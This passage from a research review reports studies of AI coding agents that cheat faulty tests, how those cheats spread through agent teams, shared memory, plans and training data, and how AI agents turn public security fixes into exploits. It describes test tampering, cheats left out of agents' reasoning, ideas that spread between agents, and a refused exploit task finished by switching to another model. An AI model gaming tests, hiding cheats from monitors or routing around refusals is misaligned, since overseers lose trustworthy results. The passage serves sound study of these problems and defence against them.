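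The closing lag therefore depends on what counts as the same exploit. It was 11 months or less for the original Go adversary, but at least 17 months for cyclic attacks as a group, counting from the first fix to the May 2024 version, and no published test shows that these attacks have stopped working. A developer who tests a fix only against the attack that prompted it will measure the shorter lag. Estimating the longer one requires letting an attacker train against the fixed program and recording how much time and computing the next successful attack takes.

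## Cheating that spreads through teams of coding agents

The adversary that beat KataGo needed more than 2,000 GPU-days of training to find the cyclic attack, whereas a coding agent can often find a reward hack just by reading the test that will check its program. The spread of such a hack therefore depends mostly on whether agents are willing to use it, and seeing a teammate cheat can change that. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this effect in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents did all of the copying and found some of the cheats themselves, but Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

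### A test that honest code cannot pass

The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark built to measure cheating. It consists of existing programming problems whose tests were altered by a language model to contradict the written instructions. If the correct answer for some input is 2, the altered test might require 3. A correct program fails that test, so a program that passes must violate the instructions. A typical cheat adds a line of code that returns 3 for that input and doesn't affect any others.

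How often agents cheat on these problems depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. On one set, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but only 1% of the time when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop if it found a faulty test and explain the fault. On a harder set based on real software projects, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could hand a faulty task to a person.

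Vaid's instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the test.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, an automatic check labeled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were accepted and correct programs were rejected.

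### One accepted cheat

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which accounts for 80% of the agents. The table shows how often it cheated in the first three experiments.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| In a team, empty record, not told this | 6% |
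| In a team, empty record, told this | 33% |
| In a team, only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

The 33% comes from the first round, when agents had no teammates' work to copy, so each agent that cheated found the cheat independently. The sentence about acceptance was enough to start the cheating. Without it, agents in teams cheated about as rarely as agents working alone, so being in a team was not the cause.

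The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The record in that experiment held whatever the live teammates had submitted, so cheats would have appeared mostly on the problems where agents were inclined to cheat anyway. Vaid removed this bias in a later experiment by planting the records and varying only the number of accepted cheats.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
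|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted cheat made agents from all three models much more likely to cheat, and seeing two more added little. The cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna roughly doubled, a much smaller change than a rise from 4% to 94%, partly because so many of its agents cheated without seeing a cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model and notes that the ranking may depend on the setting, because *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which studied how cheating spreads from agents trained to cheat, found that a Claude model copied the cheating more than an OpenAI model did.

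Copying could also affect an agent's next task. Agents that could see an accepted cheat while working on one problem cheated 70% of the time on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had an empty record both times. Both problems were part of one conversation, so the agent could still read the first cheat while working on the second problem. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record.

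### Rejections and warnings

A developer who discovers an accepted cheat can reverse the decision, but by then other agents may have read the code. In a test, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Rejecting the cheat from the start worked better when an AI reviewer read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, although the cheat was almost always labeled "rejected". In experiments where the rejection did not come from a reviewer, most agents copied the cheat. Perhaps they discounted the label because they could run the tests and see that the code passed.

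Telling agents that the record was only for information had little effect, cutting gpt-4.1's rate from 86% to 80%. Putting a note that the test was faulty beside the accepted cheat cut gpt-4.1's rate from 86% to 44% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 61% to 32%, but gpt-5.6-luna's only from 95% to 81%.

Warnings from honest agents could sharply reduce cheating. In one experiment, each agent saw an unlabeled record of the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A single message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2.

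In another experiment, the same kind of warning did much less once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat was labeled "accepted", compared with 20% if it had no label. Where the honest agent raised the problem may matter too. An abort note in the record above that agent's code made almost no difference. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without it.

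Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Hidden tests could keep a cheat from entering the record as an approved example. None of the experiments tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

### Spread through networks of 256 agents

Vaid came closest to measuring how fast cheating spreads, using 12 networks of 256 agents each. Every agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted correct code. The other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat.

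In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the free agents cheated. Three rounds later, 30% did. If the share had grown by the same factor each time, that factor would be

(30 / 11)^(1/3) ≈ 1.4 per round,

and the share would double about every two rounds. In networks where the planted honest agents also posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after the same three rounds.

Some of this growth probably came from agents finding the cheat independently. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents in its network, so its code cannot explain most of the initial 11%. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, although none of these agents had seen a cheat. With an empty record, almost none cheated, whether the team had 7 members or 256. The failures may have led agents to cheat by showing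 them that honest code would not pass.

Copying also mattered. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The 2% seems low, since at least 8% of agents must have cheated in the first round without seeing the planted cheat, but it probably includes networks with almost no cheating.

In the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater, so a single cheat does not spread on every problem. This does not show whether cheating carries over to new tasks, because each network agent worked on only one problem. The growth from 11% to 30% comes from four networks, with a total of 764 agents in each round, all working on the same problem. The factor of 1.4 therefore applies to one model on one problem, and it could be very different for other teams.

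The shape of the network may also matter, because a cheat can reach new parts of a network in fewer steps when the links between agents are random. Cheating reached 34% in random networks and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

A round also has no fixed length. It lasts as long as an agent takes to read the record, write its code and submit it, so the networks don't give a copying lag in minutes or hours. The best available clock time comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined a shared message board within a few hours of its first message and that the board was used for cheating.

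Outside an experiment, copying would be hard to tell from rediscovery, as with the duplicate reports of Linux bugs. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. Vaid's experiment avoids this problem by giving different planted records to otherwise identical agents.

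### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The record may show agents that the team or the system tolerates cheating. It may also show them how to cheat, since a teammate's cheat is working code that passes a test honest code cannot pass. Several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna help separate the two explanations, but the comparison is approximate because the experiments also differ in other details.

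| | No sign that the system accepts cheats | Told that the system accepts passing code |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 6% | 33–44% |
| A teammate's cheat in view | 64% | 96% |

In the top row, agents had no code to copy, yet permission raised the cheating rate from 6% to at least 33%. Permission therefore has an effect even when agents aren't given a method. In the left column, agents had no official approval, and a teammate's cheat raised the rate to 64%. Having a method could explain that increase, but the cheat also showed agents that a teammate was willing to cheat, which is a form of permission.

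Vaid gave agents working alone a working cheat with no named author, to show them a method without a teammate's example. The number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 of 60, a much smaller increase than a teammate's code produced. Presenting the same code as a teammate's accepted work didn't raise the number further, which is some evidence against the permission explanation. Agents that cheated in this experiment wrote their own code instead of pasting in what they had seen, so they may have learned only that a cheat would pass.

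Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision. Vaid therefore also measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 represents working alone and 1 represents being told that cheating was permitted. The model scored 0.49 on average when it saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels. The difference suggests that acceptance works like permission, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

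In an independent experiment, agents had no code to copy. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave each team member a different impossible problem. A fourth, scripted teammate then posted one of two messages or stayed silent. In one message, it said it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did so. In the other, it said it had left the faulty test failing and reported it.

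| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average effect is small partly because the teammate's message could not change how often several models cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, and 86% of its agents had written a cheat before it arrived. DeepSeek, which usually tried an honest solution first, cheated at rates from 45% to 98% depending on the message.

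Agents that cheated after reading the cheating teammate's message were also more likely to call cheating normal (13.7% against 3.4%), and some described it as the team's established practice. These results suggest that the message encouraged cheating by making it seem permitted, although it also named the technique. The honest message may have worked better than Vaid's abort note because agents saw no accepted cheat that contradicted it.

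Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, studied a rule that agents could break without any special technique. They had 12 models choose suppliers for a company under a regulation that favoured certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Telling the models what had happened to another agent, such as a fine or a lucky escape from an audit, led to large failures to comply. An agent might take such news as permission, but the news also contains information about how risky a violation is.

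Overall, the evidence is stronger for permission than for method as a cause of cheating, because a sentence saying that a cheat was accepted can cause cheating even when there is nothing to copy. Seeing a method probably adds to the effect, and may be why so many agents copy a cheat after the system has rejected it, since the code is still there.

### Ideas that spread through messages

Reward hacks earn a passing score, which gives them an advantage over most other things agents might copy from one another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether ideas can spread without such a reward. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on to others. They created mind viruses by having a language model repeatedly rewrite candidate texts and keeping the versions that spread best.

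In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One had the mind virus in its instructions and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if it wrote in its memory file that it supported the idea. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more widely than harmful ones. For example, the idea that AI systems should dominate people spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Ideas also spread poorly when the first agent could message only one other, which then had to pass the idea to the rest.

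The second setting tested longer chains. Two agents met and exchanged messages, then lost their memory of the conversation except for what they had saved in files. Newly infected agents then met others. For mind viruses that told agents to take a specific action, such as creating a file with an advertisement, infection rates fell slightly at the second step and then stayed roughly constant.

If an infected agent passes the virus on in a fraction p of its meetings, it must meet more than 1/p others for the infection to grow. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, 88% of infected agents had saved the text in a file that became part of their instructions at the next start, and they passed it on 55% of the time. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and passed it on 17% of the time. Overall, p was therefore about 0.5, so an infected agent would need to meet more than two others. Like Vaid's rounds,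 these meetings measure spread in steps rather than hours.

Ideas also tended to change as agents put them into their own words. Some mind viruses kept spreading after their original message had faded, and the most stable ones included an instruction to copy the text exactly. A reward hack doesn't need such an instruction, because agents can rewrite it freely and run the faulty test to see whether their version still works.

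Adding a short warning about mind viruses to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even when the researchers tried to develop new ones to overcome the warning. Agents with a task to do were also harder to infect than idle ones, mainly because infected agents focused on their task and didn't pass the message on. By contrast, most of Vaid's agents still cheated after a warning if the system had accepted the cheat. One likely reason is that an accepted cheat comes with a passing score, while a mind virus has only its own text to persuade agents.

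Mind viruses have so far spread poorly in more realistic conditions. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not produce a mind virus that spread there through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts distracted them. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to start a mind virus but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

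## Reward hacks passed from trained agents to other models

In most of Vaid's experiments, a person planted the first cheat. Cheating can also begin in training, when a model earns rewards by fooling a flawed test and then keeps cheating when it joins a team. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a September 2026 study by Yuepeng Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University, tracked the spread of such cheats from small trained agents to larger and more capable models. AI agents did all the copying. The study measured spread in steps from one agent to the next, so it doesn't give a copying lag in hours.

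### How the first agents learned to cheat

Hu and colleagues first trained each of four open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described ways to fool a widely used test program. They did this because a coding model might read about such tricks in technical documentation. The documents presented the tricks as behaviour that developers did not want. After ordinary training in following instructions, the models went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The models wrote code for hard programming-contest problems and earned most of their reward when it passed the tests. All four learned to write code that tampered with the test program, although their instructions at this stage did not mention cheating.

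The researchers had therefore taught the agents about the exploit in training, and reinforcement learning made them use it habitually. Both steps were necessary, since agents with only one of the two kinds of training led other models to cheat in at most 2.1% of attempts. In another version of the experiment, instructions that described and forbade the cheats only delayed the cheating and modestly reduced it.

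To identify cheats, Hu and colleagues wrote a stricter test that runs the submitted program directly, without the vulnerable test program, and compares its answers with the correct ones. They counted a submission as a confirmed cheat only if it contained one of three known kinds of tampering, passed the ordinary test and failed the strict one. A manual check of 400 confirmed cheats found no mistakes. The count leaves out other kinds of cheating, such as programs that contain the expected answers, because these pass the strict test too.

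Monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have missed many of these cheats. The agent built on Gemma-3-12B never mentioned them in its reasoning, and the one built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B left them out about 30% of the time.

### Copying from a teammate's code

The Gemma and Qwen agents then served as sources for fourteen other models. Each target model received 3, 5 or 10 programs that a source had written for other problems, with a note that all had passed the automated grader, and had one attempt at a new problem. The table shows how often the target's program was a confirmed cheat.

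| Target model | Qwen source, 3 examples | Qwen source, 10 examples | Gemma source, 3 examples | Gemma source, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 21.4% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 2.5% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
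| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Six other open-weight models | 0–0.4% | 0–0.6% | 0–1.1% | 0–0.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B copied cheats much more often when given more examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro already copied the Qwen source's cheat about 70% of the time after three examples, so its rate had less room to rise.

Both sources wrote code that makes the test program report success, but the Qwen source's cheat spread much more. It came in a separate file that looked like ordinary testing code, which a programmer might reasonably reuse on the next problem. The Gemma source usually submitted a bare command with no visible connection to the problem, so it looked less like part of a solution.

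Most of the weaker models hardly copied at all, but this may reflect a lack of skill rather than good behaviour. To copy a cheat from another problem, a model has to notice which part of the code made the solution pass and reproduce that part correctly. This may be why capability seems to have a different effect here than in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study of mind viruses, where more capable models tended to be less susceptible. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's low rates, because it is a strong coder.

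### Feedback, shared memory and plans

Coding agents usually get more than one attempt. Hu and colleagues also tested the target model with up to eight rounds of revision, showing it the error report after each failure. GPT-5.5 went on to cheat on 14.5% of the problems it failed at first when it had seen three of the Qwen source's programs, and on 24.9% when it had seen ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates were 12.8% and 19.2%.

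These figures leave out every problem that the target passed at the first attempt, whether honestly or by cheating, so they are not directly comparable with the table. But they do show that GPT-5.5 sometimes used the cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites similar evidence from single agents. In one benchmark, models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A safety test that allows only one attempt could therefore miss much of the copying.

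Cheats also spread through a shared memory. The source and the target solved the same series of twelve problems, and after each one the memory recorded both agents' code and whether it passed. When Qwen was the source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 28.7% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14.0% and GPT-5.5 in none. These rates were lower than in the first experiment, probably because the memory started empty and also filled with the target's own work.

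In the last of these experiments, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language instead of code, and the target had to turn the plan into a program. Both sources had trained only as coders, yet about 70% of the Qwen source's plans and 31% of the Gemma source's called for cheating. GPT-5.5 did not take part because filters on OpenAI's service blocked too many of the requests. The other thirteen models all produced some cheats from the Qwen source's plans, but almost none from the plans of an untampered Qwen model.

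The models that copied most from plans were not those that had copied most from code.

| Target model | Cheated after 10 code examples | Cheated after one plan | Cheated at least once when the planner could revise the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 16.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

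Llama and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could evidently write the cheat when given a plan that described it, so their near-zero rates in the first experiment came at least partly from failing to identify it in the examples. A plan is also an instruction, which a model may follow regardless of its purpose. The stronger models may have recognised an openly described cheat more easily than one that looked like part of the testing setup, although the experiment did not test this.

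### Why the ranking differs from Vaid's

Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, whereas in Vaid's experiments Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and the OpenAI models often did. The two studies had no Claude or GPT model in common, and the company that made a model is a poor guide to how it will behave. After ten of the Qwen source's examples, the rates of the three Claude models ranged from 3.8% to 84.9%.

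The two studies also gave models different instructions. Vaid forbade cheating and let agents report a faulty test, while Hu and colleagues only asked their target models to solve the problem and explained how to submit extra files. A model that follows explicit rules closely could do well in Vaid's study and badly in Hu and colleagues' study.

An honest program could pass the tests in Hu and colleagues' study, so a strong coder had less need to cheat there than in Vaid's study, where no honest program could pass. GPT-5.5 did cheat noticeably more after a failure. Hu and colleagues' definition of a confirmed cheat also excludes what Vaid's agents typically did, which was to write code for a particular test input.

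Other comparisons also give conflicting results. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. Rogero reports that the Claude models were an exception to that pattern, that the GPT models were the exception in a similar study by the coding company Cursor, and that more capable models cheated less on a third benchmark. To learn how readily a model will copy cheats, a developer would need to test it with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it will have in use.

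### When a small share of cheats grows

Suppose agents work in a series of steps, and each agent sees k passing programs from the previous step. A share x of those programs are cheats. If x is small, an agent has about a kx chance of seeing exactly one cheat and a negligible chance of seeing more. If θ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing one cheat, about kxθ of all attempts will be new cheats.

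Nearly all the other agents see only honest programs, and each of them passes the test with a probability u. The share of cheats among the programs that pass, and so go on to the next step, is therefore about kθx/u. Each step multiplies the original share by

R = kθ/u.

Hu and colleagues call R the propagation factor. A small share of cheats grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A high success rate lowers R because more honest programs pass and dilute the cheats.

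For example, suppose each agent sees five programs and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. On hard problems where honest agents succeed 40% of the time, R is 5 × 0.10 / 0.4 = 1.25. On easier problems where they succeed 80% of the time, R is 0.625. If 2% of programs are cheats at the start, five steps change that share to

2% × 1.25⁵ ≈ 6.1% on the hard problems

2% × 0.625⁵ ≈ 0.2% on the easier ones.

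The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases. Only the supply of honest solutions differs.

The theorem behind the formula makes several assumptions:

- Each agent's examples are independent random draws from the previous step's passing programs.
- The chances of cheating and of passing depend only on how many of the examples are cheats, and do not change from step to step.
- Agents never cheat unless they have seen a cheat, and honest agents sometimes pass.

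The result also applies only when the cheat has a small share of a large population. With few agents, the cheat can die out by chance even if R is above 1. If R is below 1, the cheat could still spread from a larger share, because seeing several cheats at once may be much more persuasive than seeing one.

The formula does not fit Vaid's networks, where some agents found the cheat independently and honest code could never pass. In those networks u is zero, so R is undefined. Their growth of about 1.4 per round is an observed rate, not an estimate of R.

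Hu and colleagues estimated R for two Gemini models by giving them five examples, either all honest or with one cheat among them. The highest estimate was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34), for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the cheat came with a comment justifying it. Without such a comment, R was below 1. It was also below 1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of problems.

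They then tested the formula by mixing extra correct programs into the pool at each step. They estimated that the cheats would stop growing once these programs made up about 53% of the candidates. The cheats grew with no extra programs, persisted at 36%, and died away at 53% and 69%. They ran only three chains at each level, but the results matched a specific prediction.

### How the excuses improved

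These tests used transmission chains, in which only the first agent learns from the trained source. Each later agent sees only programs from the agent before it, and these later agents all use the same untampered model. On the full set of problems, honest programs generally diluted the cheats from step to step, so Hu and colleagues also ran chains on hard problems. A problem counted as hard for a given model if that model, working alone, solved it in at most half of its attempts.

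On the hard problems, several models kept cheating after the source had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with the Gemma source's bare command, the cheating rate rose sharply between the second and third steps and stayed high. Later agents also changed the cheat, placing the command inside otherwise normal code and adding comments explaining why it was needed.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored how well the comments in each cheating program justified the cheating, from 0 for no justification to 5 for one that might convince a careful engineer. It read only the comments, since the next agent would see those too. Over nine chains, justifications became more common and more persuasive.

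The estimates of R suggest a cause, though Hu and colleagues did not isolate it. A cheat with a justification is copied more often than one without, and each agent that copies it writes its own version of the comment. The more convincing versions would then become more common, even if no agent was trying to persuade another. Users of jailbreak forums produced a similar result by sharing and reworking the prompts that succeeded.

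The change also made two other models more likely to copy the exploit. After ten examples from an agent at the sixth step, Qwen3-235B cheated 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% when the examples came from the original Gemma agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 14.7% to 83.2%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 2.5% or below on its first attempt. A test that used only the original cheat would have greatly underestimated the risk to Qwen and Gemini. These changes also violate the theorem's assumption that the chance of copying stays constant, so a chain's R can start below 1 and later rise above it.

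### Teams that favour the cheater

A team can give a cheating agent more influence even if no other agent copies it. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, a coordinating model assigned each problem to one of four coders: a cheating source and three untampered models. The coordinator could see each coder's past programs and pass record, along with labels for size and cost. Several of the coordinators tested chose the cheating source more often than they chose an honest version of the source model. The preference remained when the researchers removed the labels, so the source's low price cannot fully explain it.

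The coordinator's goal was to get problems solved correctly, but it relied on a record from the test that the source had learned to pass by cheating. If the team shares its code, each extra assignment to the source also exposes the other agents to more cheats. The propagation factor omits this effect because it assumes that all passing programs come from agents equally likely to cheat.

In other teams, several agents tried a problem and another model combined their work. When both the source and at least one of three honest coders had passed the ordinary test, the final program was a confirmed cheat less than 1% of the time. When only the source had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a cheat in 23.1% of cases with the Qwen source and 42.7% with the Gemma source. Most other models delivered cheats much less often. As in the chains, cheating was most likely to survive when the team had no honest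 solution that passed.

### What code review can stop

The simplest review is to have the coder check its own work before submitting it. Hu and colleagues tried this with plans from the Qwen source, without naming any particular cheat in the request. Every coder they tested cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes.

A separate reviewing model blocked most cheats. Most reviewers were more likely to approve a cheat when told that the code had passed all its tests, even though the cheat had faked that result. Reviewers given this information also tended to approve cheats from the stronger, closed-weight coding models more often than cheats from open-weight ones.

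When the reviewer could send code back for revision, every reviewing model reduced the share of cheats that the team delivered, in several cases to almost nothing. But even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. This wastes work, and it can also help cheats to spread by removing honest programs that would have diluted them. If a reviewer approves a fraction a of the cheats and a fraction b of the other passing programs, the propagation factor becomes

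R × a/b.

With the measured R of 3.40, a hypothetical reviewer that approves 20% of cheats and 90% of honest programs would reduce the factor to about 0.76, and the cheat would die out. If the same reviewer approved only half of the honest programs, the factor would be 1.36 and the cheat would keep spreading. The formula assumes that agents no longer see rejected code, but in Vaid's experiment with a reviewer, rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and many agents cheated after seeing them.

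*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for cheating in programming, also found that an AI judge detected clear cases very well and that hidden tests added little. Hidden tests can catch a program written to give particular answers, but they would do little against the cheats in Hu and colleagues' study if they ran in the same vulnerable test program, because the cheating code would make it report success on those tests too. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking final submissions with a separate test that lacks the flaw, and treating code, plans and memory entries from other agents as untrusted.

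### Cheats that pass through training data

A cheat can also reach a model that never works with the one that first used it, because developers often train smaller models on a stronger model's solutions, some of which may be cheats. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with arithmetic puzzles. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept only those that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which passed because o4-mini had tampered with the test when it could not solve the puzzle.

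The researchers took models that had not learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone and trained them on these solutions. The models rarely cheated at first, but after reinforcement learning one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of puzzles. It used the same kind of tampering as the training examples, whereas a model that had discovered cheating independently used a different kind. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, and two smaller models cheated on less than 20% of puzzles.

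In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how cheats spread between tasks within one model, not between agents, but their work may help explain which cheats survive training. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, these answers fell from about 13% of the model's rewarded responses to 2.5% after training. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, its share after training averaged 16.0%, though it varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, which makes larger changes at each training step, the model clearly came to favour the shared wrong answer.

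The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on other problems, while training on one that rejects it has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

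Code that fools the test program works on every problem, so training might reinforce it more than a cheat that fits a single test. Li and colleagues suggest this could help explain why Khalifa and colleagues saw cheating grow so much, but they have not tested the idea on a language model. In their small model, which flaw they repaired first also mattered. After training, the model was 98.7% accurate if they had removed the wrong answer that worked everywhere, compared with 90.9% if they had removed an equal number of scattered errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

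## Software fixes that reveal the flaw to attackers

Repairing a faulty test stops agents from cheating it in the same way again. Repairing software in public is riskier, because the fix shows anyone who reads it where the flaw was but protects users only once they install it. Before then, attackers can reconstruct the exploit from the fix, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag. Reports from 2026 describe AI systems doing this in times ranging from ten minutes to four days. However, those times were not all measured between the same events, and attacks that came before any fix strongly affect the best-known average in the field.

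### What a fix gives away

A security fix often changes only a few lines of code, even in a large program with millions of them. Someone who compares the code before and after the fix learns that a flaw exists, roughly where it is and often what kind of mistake caused it. They still have to work out how to reach the flaw from outside the program, but they no longer have to search the rest of the code.

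Open-source projects often publish a fix before most users can install it. A developer posts the change so that others can check it, the maintainers add it to the main code, and a new release follows. Companies that keep their code secret publish only the finished update, but an attacker can compare it with the previous version to see what changed. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues described a system that automated this comparison. It compared five Microsoft programs before and after an update and produced inputs that triggered the repaired flaws, usually within minutes. An input that triggers a flaw is not always a complete attack, and the system relied on specialised analysis tools.

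Language models can do similar work on many more kinds of program, and sometimes they need only a description of the flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent built on GPT-4 the published descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 13 of them. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. Much of the difficulty for that agent was evidently knowing what to look for. The test was small, though, and current agents would probably exploit more of the flaws without the descriptions.

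### Probes ten minutes after a fix appeared

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes an August 2026 post by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and a core maintainer of the compiler for the programming language OCaml. Developers had shared a fix in an OCaml project for discussion, which normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considered a release within a week or two reasonable. About ten minutes after the fix appeared, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving probes, the kind of requests an attacker sends to find out whether a site has a particular flaw.

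The probes show that somebody was looking for a flaw at that moment, but not who it was or whether an AI agent was involved. A conventional program could watch public code and send standard test requests just as quickly. Willison does not mention a successful break-in.

Websites also receive many such probes from programs that test every address they can find, so the timing could be a coincidence. If the site usually received one probe of this kind an hour, the chance of at least one arriving in any ten-minute period would be 1 − exp(−10/60), or about 15%, compared with 0.7% if it usually received one a day. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories.

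Even if that is right, ten minutes is the time between the public fix and the first apparent response to it. It is not the copying lag, because someone had discovered the flaw before the fix was written, and a probe is only a search for a vulnerable site, which may fail.

*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's account of finding the exploit with AI agents "just by knowing roughly what it was about". This second finding holds regardless of who sent the probes. An attacker with the same hint could have used the flaw well before the public fix. One company's safeguards did not prevent the search, because Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro when Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task.

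Unlike most attackers, Madhavapeddy was a maintainer who knew that the flaw was real and could recognise the right answer when an agent found it. The test shows that a rough hint can be enough, but not how often, because neither Willison nor Schneier reports how long the agents took or how many attempts they needed.

Hints about a flaw are harder to contain than its fix, because people working under an embargo have to discuss the flaw. An outsider who learns only the general subject may be able to work out the rest. Details can also leak, as they did with the PHP flaws of October 2026. In the simple model of rediscovery, a hint raises r, the daily chance of finding the flaw, for every searcher who hears it. Willison writes that discovery at this speed appears incompatible with how open-source projects now run embargoes.

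### A system that turned fixes into attacks

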